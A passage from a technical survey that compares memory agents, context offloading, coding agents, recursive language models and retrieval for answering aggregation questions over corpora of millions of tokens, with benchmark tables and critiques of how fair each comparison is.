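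This is a crude way to assign credit. A careless update gets a positive advantage if the final answer is right, and a good one gets a negative advantage if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. *InfoMem* (2026) points out that better and worse memories earn the same reward when both lead to the right answer. Over thousands of questions, though, useful updates should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

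The training questions came mainly from HotpotQA, which requires a reader to link facts from different Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues mixed the relevant articles with others to make texts of 200 articles, or about 30,000 tokens. They removed about half of the questions because a small Qwen model could answer them without the articles. A second stage added harder questions, with texts of up to 60,000 tokens. At 5,000 tokens per chunk, the longest training texts had about 12 chunks.

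### Results up to 3.5 million tokens

The main test used 128 other HotpotQA questions, padded with 50 to 6,400 articles. The table gives the percentage answered correctly. The untrained row comes from Li and colleagues, who ran the same procedure on the original Qwen2.5-14B with a larger memory of 4,096 tokens. The other rows come from Yu and colleagues.

| Text length in tokens | 7,000 | 28,000 | 112,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 | 1.75 million | 3.5 million |
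|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent-14B, trained | 80.5 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Memory agent, untrained | 62.2 | 56.3 | 42.2 | 33.3 | 21.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, full-window reading | 60.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B with 8 retrieved articles | 78.1 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 64.8 |

MemAgent-14B's score fell by only 9.4 points as the text became 500 times as long. The longest texts required about 700 memory updates, nearly 60 times as many as in training. Qwen2.5-14B-1M answered none of the questions correctly at 896,000 tokens, even though texts of that length fit in its million-token window.

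Part of MemAgent's lead is unrelated to text length. At 7,000 tokens, which is only two chunks, it was already 20 points ahead of Qwen2.5-14B-1M. Much of that gap probably exists because MemAgent had trained on HotpotQA questions. Sandlund criticises the study for testing mainly on the kind of data used in training, and for comparing MemAgent only with other small models.

The retrieval system also stayed within five points of MemAgent up to 896,000 tokens, although it passed eight retrieved articles to a model with no training on these questions. At 224,000 tokens it was slightly ahead, by 78.1% to 77.3%. Retrieving more articles had raised its score at almost every length, and Yu and colleagues tried no more than eight. MemAgent led by 6 to 9 points on the longest texts, but these results don't show that a memory is generally better than search for linking a few facts.

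Yu and colleagues also tested MemAgent on LongBench-QA, which combines five sets of questions about shorter but denser texts, including novels and scientific papers. MemAgent-14B averaged 51.0, compared with 42.0 for the original Qwen2.5-14B and 50.7 for QwenLong-L1, a reasoning model more than twice as large. The best retrieval setting averaged 47.3. The paper reports 39.4, apparently because Yu and colleagues divided the total by six instead of five. MemAgent's lead over retrieval is therefore about 4 points, not 12.

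Training accounts for most of the improvement on long texts. At 896,000 tokens, the trained MemAgent scored 75.8% and the untrained agent 21.6%. Li and colleagues found that full-window reading scored 3.9% at that length, but beat the untrained agent at 7,000 tokens, 68.8% to 62.2%. They attribute the untrained agent's decline on longer texts mainly to facts that it wrote down and later lost. On LongBench-QA, Yu and colleagues found that a memory without training helped only slightly or made the answers worse.

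Training also helped a newer model. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model both to read in one pass and to work as a memory agent. On tasks of 1 to 4 million tokens, the trained model scored 9.48 points higher than the original model did as a memory agent, and 15.26 points higher than the original did reading in one pass.

### Keeping a few facts

Yu and colleagues tested whether MemAgent misses facts in the middle of a text or loses early ones after many overwrites. Moving the key facts to different positions never lowered the score by more than 4 points, or five questions, at any length tested. In one arrangement, some of the evidence was at the very beginning and the rest at the very end. At 448,000 tokens, the early evidence had to survive about 90 overwrites, but MemAgent-14B scored 6 points higher than with the facts in random positions.

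Memory size made little difference. Yu and colleagues varied the memory from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and adjusted the chunk length to keep the combined length constant. MemAgent-14B's average on LongBench-QA was 51.0 with the smallest memory and 48.5 with the largest. On three needle-in-a-haystack tests at 512,000 tokens, scores were between 97% and 100% for all four memory sizes.

HotpotQA questions require little memory, which helps explain these results. Each question usually depends on two facts, even when it is padded with thousands of other articles. A model that recognises the facts can write them in perhaps 50 tokens, leaving most of even the smallest memory free. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) also used padded questions of this kind to test a later agent that can revisit earlier memories.

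MemAgent shows that a small model can read millions of tokens and keep a few facts. But the main argument for reading everything is that some questions depend on evidence spread throughout the corpus, and MemAgent's padded HotpotQA questions don't test this.

### Counting with a small memory

The analyst's question about how many companies took in more cash from financing than from operations does test a running memory. MemAgent would read the 300 reports in 600 chunks and overwrite its memory after each chunk.

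The memory could still be very short. Partway through, it might read: "211 companies finished, 67 with more cash from financing. Now reading Northwick: operations £41 million, financing not yet seen." The unfinished entry matters because a chunk can end between the two figures. This memory takes about 30 tokens and would be hardly any longer after 3,000 companies.

To find every pair of companies that share an auditor and a region, the memory has to hold the name, auditor and region of every company so far, because any of them might match a later one. With 300 companies, a memory of 1,024 tokens has room for about 3.4 tokens per company, which is barely enough for a name. A memory of 4,096 tokens would have room for about 14 per company, which might be enough with abbreviations, but with 1,200 companies that would fall back to 3.4.

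So whether an aggregation question suits a fixed memory depends on what the model must carry forward:

| Question | What the memory must hold | Does it grow with the number of companies? |
|---|---|---|
| How many took in more cash from financing? | One count | Hardly |
| What is the average revenue? | A total and a count | Hardly |
| Which five have the highest revenue? | Five names and figures | No |
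| How many use each auditor? | One count per auditor | Only if there are more auditors |
| What is the median revenue? | Every revenue figure | Yes |
| Which pairs share an auditor and a region? | Three facts per company | Yes |

Sandlund's small model, which divides a document among sub-calls with windows of 8,000 tokens, shows a similar contrast on two word-counting tasks from RULER. On one, it scored 0.93 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. On the other, in which filler words make up a larger share of longer documents, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.18. Sandlund attributes this drop to the model discarding information it later needed when it combined results. Each task had only five questions at each length, but the drop is very large.

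Even a tally that fits can be wrong, because a long text gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a figure or miscopying the count at each update. The chance of 600 updates without a mistake is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the error rate is 1 in 100, that chance drops to about 0.2%. Some mistakes would cancel out, and an analyst may not mind being off by one or two.

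*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) tested counting directly, using a different memory agent from MemAgent. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent was right 73% of the time with 10 transactions, 67% with 20, and 20% with 50. Retrieving 20 passages instead gave 100%, 73% and 0%. The individual scores suggest only about five attempts per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the memory agent could sometimes count 50 transactions when a search limited to 20 passages could not, as supporters of compaction would predict. But it failed most of the time with 50 transactions, which is a small number to track.

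Anthropic's documentation advises against summary compaction for tasks that require exact state across many variables. One remedy is to have the model specify what to count and a program count it. In an example from *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), Qwen3-32B read a history of 150 actions and miscounted five of the eight action types. When a program counted them, the model reported all eight totals correctly.

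## The case for leaving the text outside and letting the model inspect it

The program in the last example could count the actions correctly because it still had the full history. Context offloading keeps a whole corpus available in the same way.

Supporters of offloading argue that retrieval and compaction select passages or drop details before it is clear which ones will matter. Offloading avoids this because the model can always go back to the source. Suppose the analyst gets the number of companies that took in more cash from financing than from operations, then asks for the same count without the banks. A memory agent that kept only the total would have to read all 300 reports again, while an offloading system would still have the reports and probably a table of the cash figures.

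*PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accessed state, the text in its window at a given moment, from its accessible state, everything it can reach with its tools. Offloading keeps the accessed state small and the accessible state large. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue that this is possible for any task with a long input, because storing the input and giving the model a tool to read parts of it turns the task into a series of short steps. They are right, but the stored text helps only if the model opens it.

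### Forerunners

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) modelled MemGPT, an early system of this kind, on the way an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. They call the model's window the main context and everything else the external context. When the window is about 70% full, the system warns the model, which can then save important facts. When the window is full, the system removes perhaps half of the messages and leaves a summary in their place. The removed messages stay in a database, which the model can search by writing a function call.

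Packer and colleagues tested this on questions about specific details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. The test favoured MemGPT because summaries tend to lose such details, but the gap is still very large.

Coding agents now offload their tool results in much the same way. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes any output longer than 8,000 characters to a file and leaves a 500-character preview and the file's path in the window. With this change, typical sessions lasted 30 to 40 turns before the window overflowed, up from 15 to 20.

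### Coding agents and folders of text

A coding agent can treat a supplied corpus as if it were source code. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, a question and the path to a file or folder, but didn't tell it how to search.

One question required identifying a professional gamer who plays a game from a company whose co-founder is married to a parenting expert. Codex searched for Riot Games, found its co-founder Brandon Beck, searched for his wife, and looked for players of Riot's game Valorant. This is agentic search done with ordinary file commands instead of a retrieval system.

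Codex worked differently when it had to count. When asked which user had the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences, it wrote a Python program that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never". It checked some of the output, added rules for phrases such as "only one", and ran the program again. The program checks every pair instantly, but it can miss contradictions that use none of those words, such as "the shop was open" and "the shop was shut".

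The layout of the files may matter too. On 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, Codex scored 89% when each document had its own file and 83% when a single file held them all. With separate files, it ran about 40% fewer searches and extracted specific line ranges about seven times as often. The six-question gap could be due to chance, but separate files are also easier for a person to check, so the analyst might as well keep the 300 files separate.

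A recursive language model's program can instead pass each sentence pair, or each batch of pairs, to a model that reads them for meaning. A coding agent of 2025 could also hand work to sub-agents, but it had to write out each request itself, which is impractical for 1,772 pairs. That difference is shrinking. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab note in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) that Claude Code and Codex have since adopted sub-agents that a program can call.

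### The loop of a recursive language model

Alex Zhang introduced RLMs in a blog post in October 2025, according to Prime Intellect, a company that has made them a major focus of its research. Zhang and colleagues published their paper in December and revised it in 2026. Part of the idea appeared earlier in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), where a model working in a programming session could start further sessions for sub-tasks.

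An RLM takes in a text and returns a text, like an ordinary model, but a loop runs in between:

1. The harness starts a Python session and stores the whole input in a variable. It also adds a function that sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply.
2. The main model, called the root, receives only a short description of the input, such as its length, its first few words and how to access the rest.
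3. The root writes some code, and the session runs it. The code can search the input, cut it into pieces, or call a model on any piece. The results stay in variables.
4. The root sees a shortened version of whatever the code printed, and writes more code.
5. When the root sets a variable named as the final answer, the harness returns the contents of that variable.

The *RLM* documentation page for DSPy, a software library that implements the method, describes this as splitting the context into a variable space and a token space. The variable space can hold millions of tokens, while the token space holds only what the root has selected to read.

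Shortening the output in step 4 keeps the root's window from filling up quickly. If each turn adds at most 4,000 tokens, a 272,000-token window allows 68 turns, and each turn's code can make thousands of sub-calls.

Zhang and colleagues print the log of GPT-5 answering a question about who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It had to find the answer in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 first searched for words from the question, such as "beauty pageant", and for its own guesses at the dish and the region. It then sent part of a promising document to a sub-call, which returned the winner's name. Two more sub-calls confirmed the name, and the answer was correct.

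GPT-5 read only a tiny part of the corpus here and found the right part by guessing good keywords. An RLM can therefore miss evidence for the same reasons as a search agent when a question depends on a few facts.

### Three design choices

Zhang and colleagues argue that three differences make their loop, the RLM, much more capable than a similar-looking agent that can also run code, search and make sub-calls.

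The first difference is that the root model gets a variable referring to the input, rather than the input. The other agent starts with the full text in its context window, so the text has to fit, and the agent has to start compacting once the window is full.

Second, an RLM can return a variable as its answer. The other agent has to write its answer token by token, so its answer can't exceed the model's output limit. An RLM can build a list of thousands of items in Python and return it without the root model reading it.

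The third, which they call perhaps the most important, is that code can call the model. The other agent has to write out each task it delegates, so it might delegate five or ten. An RLM can put the call inside a loop and run it once for every report, or even every pair of reports.

Recursion depth is the number of layers of calls below the root. At depth 0, the root has the Python session but can't call a model. At depth 1, the default, each sub-call goes to an ordinary model that reads its piece directly. At depth 2, a sub-call can be another RLM with its own session and sub-calls. This could help if one company's report were too long for a single context window, though deeper recursion sometimes makes results worse.

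### The analyst's two hard questions

To count the companies that took in more cash from financing than from operations, the root could write something like this:

```
rows = []
for report in reports:
    reply = ask_model("Give the net cash from operations "
                      "and from financing.", report)
    rows.append(read_figures(reply))

answer = number of rows where financing > operations
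```

The loop makes 300 sub-calls, and each reads one report in a fresh context window. The system reads all 3 million tokens, but no call reads more than 10,000 of them, and the program does the counting. With 600 reports, the loop would make 600 sub-calls, each as easy as before.

The root could also put several reports in each call. Zhang and colleagues suggested ten documents per sub-call in their instructions to GPT-5, which would mean 30 calls of about 100,000 tokens each. Using fewer calls makes each one longer, which increases the risk of context rot.

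An exact count is still hard to get. If each sub-call has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a company wrong, the chance of 300 correct results is about 5%, and the expected number of mistakes is three. But a mistake about one company can't affect the result for another, as it could if a memory agent miscopied its running total. The program also keeps all 300 rows, so the root can find the ones with missing or odd figures and check those reports again.

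The pair question needs only a little more code:

```
groups = {}
for report in reports:
    reply = ask_model("Name the company, its auditor "
                      "and its region.", report)
    company, auditor, region = read_names(reply)
    add company to groups[auditor, region]

answer = []
for companies in groups:
    answer += every pair of companies
```

This also takes only 300 sub-calls, not one for each of the 44,850 pairs, because the program matches the companies and builds the list.

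The code works only if each auditor's name is written the same way in every report. If one report has "EY" and another has "Ernst & Young", the code will put the two companies in different groups. The root could print the list of auditors, which is short, and merge the duplicates. Even if the sub-calls get 95% of companies right, both companies will be right in only about 90% of pairs.

Some pair questions need a model to make the comparison. If the analyst asked which companies give conflicting accounts of the same dispute, a program couldn't decide by matching names. The root would have to narrow down the candidates first, or make as many as 44,850 sub-calls.

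### Four tasks with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues compared RLMs with other methods on four tasks. Three of them, BrowseComp-Plus, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, are the tests on which GPT-5 struggled with full-window reading. The fourth, CodeQA, asks multiple-choice questions about software repositories. The RLM used GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also ran with GPT-5.

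| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tokens of text per question* | *23,000 to 4.2 million* | *6 to 11 million* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| Full-window reading | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
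| OpenCode, text in files | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Moving the text out of the prompt made the biggest difference on the two tasks with the longest texts. It raised OpenCode's score from 18.0 to 64.0 on CodeQA and from 0.0 to 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents couldn't fit in the context window. Sub-calls added little on these tasks, and OpenCode did slightly better than the RLM on both. For questions that depend on a few facts or files, a coding agent with the text in a folder seems to be enough.

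Sub-calls mattered more when the model had to judge every item, since inspecting the text with code helps little if code can't make the judgement. On OOLONG, the RLM scored 56.0 with sub-calls and 36.0 without them, and the lower score was worse than full-window reading. Zhang and colleagues saw runs without sub-calls fall back on keyword rules, as Codex did with its list of negative words.

On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM scored 43.9 even without sub-calls, while OpenCode scored 4.8 with the same text in files. Both could write programs, so the gap may come from the second design choice, which lets an RLM return a long list from a variable, whereas a coding agent usually types its reply. In one run, the correct procedure led to 131 matching users, so the full list would contain 8,515 pairs. The experiment didn't separately test whether this difference in returning answers explains the gap.

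That run used Qwen3-Coder-480B and shows how an RLM can still fail. The model classified the items through sub-calls, found the users and stored the list of pairs. It then rebuilt the list several times to check it, but wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

Qwen3-Coder generally did worse than GPT-5, and the order of the methods changed:

| Method, with Qwen3-Coder-480B | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
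|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-window reading | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code agent with keyword search | 24.0 | 12.7 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
| Compaction agent | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| OpenCode, text in files | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| RLM with sub-calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

The RLM with sub-calls again came first on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. But on CodeQA the RLM did better without sub-calls, and on BrowseComp-Plus OpenCode led it by 13 points. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder made far more sub-calls than GPT-5, sometimes one for every line of text, despite a warning against this in its instructions.

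### How fair was the comparison?

The comparison is a weaker test of compaction than it looks, because the GPT-5 runs used the much smaller GPT-5-nano for summarising, to save money. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano gave comparable results on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but they report no such check for the other tasks.

A bigger problem is that the compaction agent summarised only when its window was full. The OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs texts fit easily in GPT-5's window, so the agent may never have compacted anything. Its scores, 46.0 and 0.1, are almost the same as those for full-window reading, and so are its costs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a running summary would handle an aggregation question.

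The comparison also did not include a trained memory agent such as MemAgent. MemAgent's fixed-size memory would be far too small to hold a list of 8,515 pairs, but the agent might do reasonably well on OOLONG's counting tasks.

The search agent had a search tool only on BrowseComp-Plus. For the other three tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed the tool and put all the text in the prompt of the agent, which could also run code. Its scores of 38.0 on OOLONG and 24.7 on OOLONG-Pairs therefore aren't evidence about retrieval.

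Even on BrowseComp-Plus, the search agent's score of 51.0 probably understates what search can do, because the agent used only keyword search. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 an embedding search over the full collection of 100,000 documents, and it answered 72.5% of 200 questions correctly. That collection is 100 times as large as the one Zhang and colleagues used, which consisted of the necessary documents and randomly selected ones that are relatively easy to rule out. Codex, with the files in a folder and no search index, scored 88.5% on the full collection, so offloading still scored higher than search, but by 16 points rather than 40.

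The samples were also small, with 150 questions for BrowseComp-Plus, 50 for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, the RLM's lead is equivalent to two questions over OpenCode and five over the compaction agent, and each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The RLM's lead on OOLONG-Pairs is hard to attribute to chance, although Zhang and colleagues designed those 20 questions themselves.

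### Results from other groups

Cao and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on longer aggregation tasks, with 200 questions in each set. OOLONG-Real contains questions about transcripts of role-playing games, such as which spell a character cast last in each episode. LongBench-v2 has many kinds of questions about long documents.

| Method, with GPT-5 | OOLONG-synth | OOLONG-Real | LongBench-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
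| *Average tokens of text* | *536,000* | *385,000* | *188,000* |
| Direct reading, in several windows if needed | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 |
| Basic retrieval | 45.5 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| RLM | 64.4 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| Codex, text in a file | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 |

Codex beat the RLM on all three sets, including the two that require aggregation. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with OpenCode on OOLONG. However, they used only one of the OOLONG-synth datasets, which requires sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, while Cao and colleagues sampled from all of them. Keyword rules may work better on some of the other datasets, and Codex may be a better agent than OpenCode. OOLONG also gives partial credit for numbers that are close, so a rough count can still earn a good score. Whatever the reason for the difference, sub-calls are not always necessary for aggregation.

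On LongBench-v2, offloading barely helped. Codex wrote almost no code there and scored about the same as direct reading.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the RLM experiment with two other models. On 20 OOLONG questions, an RLM raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2 from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's gain is misleading because, according to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers when it read the text directly but gave them in the wrong format. Some of Kimi K2's errors in the RLM were also formatting errors, such as returning a line of Python instead of a number. The texts were at most about 65,000 tokens long, so the test is weak evidence about large corpora, though it does show that an RLM adds new ways to fail. On a simple needle-in-a-haystack test, both models scored 100% without the RLM, but with it DeepSeek scored 85% and Kimi K2 90%.

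The drop was much larger in *DAR* (2026), which tests how well models apply written rules to cases. On its airline questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.863 when reading directly, 0.889 in an ordinary agent harness, and 0.125 in an RLM. On numerical questions from another set, its score fell from 0.692 to 0.114, while on yes-or-no questions it hardly changed. A rule and its exceptions often have to be read together, so splitting them between sub-calls could lower scores. The RLM's ten-turn limit or the software could also have caused the drop.

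### A larger test with a newer model

The 2026 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, two of whose three authors also invented the RLM, compares the methods on eight benchmarks totaling about 3,500 questions. All the methods used Qwen3.8-27B, which had no special training for any of them. The file agent, Pi, is a coding agent that has sub-agents and is given the text in a file.

| Benchmark | Tokens of text | Full-window reading | File agent | Code without sub-calls | RLM |
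|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLongBench | 31,000 | 58.2 | 38.2 | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| CTC-Bench | 32,000 to 1 million | 7.9 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 19.1 |
| LongReason | 118,000 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| OOLONG-Real | 175,000 | 20.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 33.3 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 278,000 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| CorpusQA | 451,000 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| LooGLE-v2 | 675,000 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
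| BrowseComp-Plus | 456 million | 0.0 | 54.0 | 34.7 | 64.8 |
| Average | | 30.5 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 46.1 |

The RLM had the best average by nearly 10 points, but it came first on only four of the eight benchmarks. Full-window reading scored highest on OBLIQ-Bench and on ExpertLongBench, which has the shortest texts. The ExpertLongBench result fits an earlier finding with GPT-5, where the RLM was consistently better only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Real, the RLM beat the file agent by 16.5 points, whereas Cao and colleagues had found Codex 10.7 points ahead of the RLM. The two groups used different models and different coding agents, so the results don't settle which kind of offloading is better at aggregation.

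The model also has to be good enough to use the tools. With Qwen3-30B, an older and weaker model, full-window reading averaged 22.6, the file agent 19.0 and the untrained RLM 15.3. A model that writes poor code or makes poor sub-calls can do worse with access to the whole corpus than when it reads as much as fits in its window.

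## Can a search find all the evidence a question needs?

Retrieval assumes that the evidence fits in a few passages and that those passages resemble the question. Both assumptions hold for the analyst's question about Northwick's revenue. The first fails for the cash-flow question, which needs figures from all 300 reports. It also fails for the question about which company is closest to running out of cash, and there the second fails too, because the signs of trouble may share no words with the question.

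### The odds of finding everything

If a search finds each needed passage with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it finds all *n* passages with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Passages needed | Chance of finding them all | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 36% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 300 | about 1 in 5 million | 15 |

For an even chance of finding all 300, the search would have to find each one with a probability of about 99.8%.

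Real misses aren't independent, so it helps to have measurements. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, searched 609 news articles for the two to four facts that each of 2,255 questions required. The top 10 chunks contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. For a sample of 50 questions, they also counted the individual facts and had GPT-5 answer from the chunks:

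| Chunks retrieved | Needed facts found | Questions with every fact found | Questions GPT-5 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.3% | 14% | 58% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 28% | 60% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 58% | 72% |
| 200 | 96.3% | 90% | 78% |

If the misses at 10 chunks were independent, the search would have found every fact for 6% to 25% of the questions, depending on how many facts each one needed. The actual figure was 28%, so assuming independence seems to give a slightly low estimate at 10 chunks. At 200 chunks, the same assumption gives 86% to 93%, which is about right.

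GPT-5 also answered many questions correctly without all the evidence. How much a missing passage matters depends on the question. Suppose the search finds the figures for 285 of the 300 companies. If the analyst wants to know which company has the highest revenue, the answer is wrong only if that company is among the 15 missing, which has a 5% chance of happening. If 100 companies took in more cash from financing than from operations, a count of them will be about 95, which may be close enough, but a list of them will almost certainly be incomplete.

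The passages a search finds may also be unrepresentative. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, asked for the average number of goals per tournament at the 22 men's football World Cups up to 2022. Retrieval found the totals for only 13 tournaments, and the model correctly divided 1,739 goals by 13 to get 133.8. The true average is 123.64. A reader who didn't count the totals could not tell from the arithmetic that nine tournaments were missing.

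### The limit on the number of chunks

Most retrieval systems also fix the number of chunks in advance. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, define the full answer to a "find all" question *q* over a corpus *C* as

Ans(q, C) = ⋃ Ans(q, c), taken over every chunk c in C

where Ans(q, c) is the set of matching items in one chunk. A retrieval system takes the union over its top *k* chunks only. With *k* = 50, it covers at most 50 of the analyst's 300 reports, and fewer if several of the chunks come from the same one.

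A modern context window easily fits one 256-token chunk from each of the 300 reports, or 76,800 tokens in total, but raising the search limit to 300 chunks would not guarantee one from each report. An ordinary search ranks all 13,500 chunks together, so 300 nearly identical cash-flow statements compete with one another and with the commentary on them. To get one chunk from each report, the system would have to search the reports separately, which requires someone to recognise that the question is about every report.

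### CorpusQA

The analyst's cash-flow question comes from *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to test this problem. It uses real financial, education and property documents that have at least 10,240 tokens and plenty of tables and figures.

For reliability, the reference answers were computed from a table with a row for each company, university or other entity. Some of the data came from structured sources. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-Max extracted each value several times, and a value was kept only if a clear majority of the results agreed on it. A model then translated each question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and a program ran the query on the table. The systems under test received the original documents, not the table.

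Reviewers checked 1,000 extracted records from each of the two collections that relied on models, and agreed with 94.1% of the records in one and 99.0% in the other. Second reviewers found the models correct in every disputed case. The reviewers checked the table but not the SQL, so a question translated incorrectly into SQL could still have a wrong official answer. Lu and colleagues also dropped documents when the models didn't agree on a value, which probably left a corpus that is easier to read than most.

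An easy question asks for the five universities with the highest enrolment. A hard one asks for the average graduation rate of universities that admit fewer than half their applicants, and then for the universities in that group that beat the average by more than 15 percentage points. There are 329 questions at each of four sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

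| Size of corpus | 128,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average tokens* | *92,500* | *905,000* | *3.71 million* | *7.84 million* |
| Full-window reading | 80.2 | 50.7 | – | – |
| Memory agent | 67.6 | 45.0 | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| Retrieval | 55.9 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that retrieval collapses and that memory agents are more promising. Retrieval clearly did collapse in the system they tested. But at the two corpus sizes Gemini could read whole, full-window reading beat both methods. The only exception among the four collections was the Chinese financial reports at 1 million tokens, where the memory agent scored 56.8% and full-window reading scored 50.6%.

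The memory agent also failed on most questions in the larger corpora, getting nearly four out of five wrong at 4 million tokens and nearly nine out of ten wrong at 10 million. The agent was Gemini following MemAgent's procedure without MemAgent's training, so a trained model might do better.

A smaller comparison pitted a human expert against Qwen3-30B, with 12 questions at each size:

| Size of corpus | 128,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
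|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 75.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, full-window reading | 66.7 | 20.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B, memory agent | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

The expert had 90 minutes per question and gave up or ran out of time on every question at the two largest sizes, so those zeros are weak evidence of what a person could do with a week and a spreadsheet. On these questions, the memory agent beat full-window reading at 1 million tokens, the opposite of the overall result with Gemini. But with only 12 questions, each is worth about 8 percentage points, and a score of 20.0% isn't possible, so the 20.0% figure must leave out some questions.

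### What retrieval's supporters can reply

Supporters of retrieval can fairly object that the scores of 2.4% and 1.2% on the largest corpora mostly reflect a limit on the number of chunks the system fetched. At 10 million tokens, and in three of the four collections at 4 million, it fetched fewer chunks than there were documents. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made accurate answers impossible.

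The results on the smaller corpora are harder to dismiss. Every document had at least 10,240 tokens, so an average corpus in the smallest set held at most nine documents, yet retrieval scored 24 points below full-window reading. That gap is roughly what the earlier arithmetic suggests, because a search that finds each of nine passages with probability 0.95 finds them all only 63% of the time. At 1 million tokens, with at most 88 documents in an average corpus, the gap was 33 points.

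*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes retrieving whole documents instead of chunks, which keeps the figures in each document together. That could help when a question concerns 20 reports out of 300, but for a question about all 300, it means reading the entire corpus.

The other objection is that Lu and colleagues did not test an agent that could search repeatedly, although *Realize What Matters* (2026) later ran a coding agent and an RLM on CorpusQA. An agent could search the reports one at a time and notice which figures were still missing. It could also use a map of the corpus. In *Follow the Entities* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 found the right documents more reliably and gave better answers when they had such a map, but four other ways of organising the corpus did not consistently help.

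Agents find a smaller share of the evidence when there is more of it. *ScholarQuest* (2026) tested agents that search for academic papers. The best one found 40.5% of the correct papers on average when a question had 5 to 25 of them, and 27.8% when it had 151 to 200. The agents had limited search budgets, so some of the decline may come from running out of searches.

### Agents told to find every document

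More recently, *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested much stronger models. Agents that could search files and write code were told to find every matching document in ten collections, such as all the court decisions that misstate a precedent or all the clinical notes that contain an error. The full collections held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, and about one in twenty matched.

The table shows averages over 100 runs, each on a random half of a collection. Recall is the share of matching documents that the agent returned, and precision is the share of returned documents that matched. The last column shows the number of tokens each system processed divided by the number in the corpus.

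| System | Recall | Precision | Tokens processed / tokens in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol in Codex | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6-Astra in Codex | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading every document | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 |

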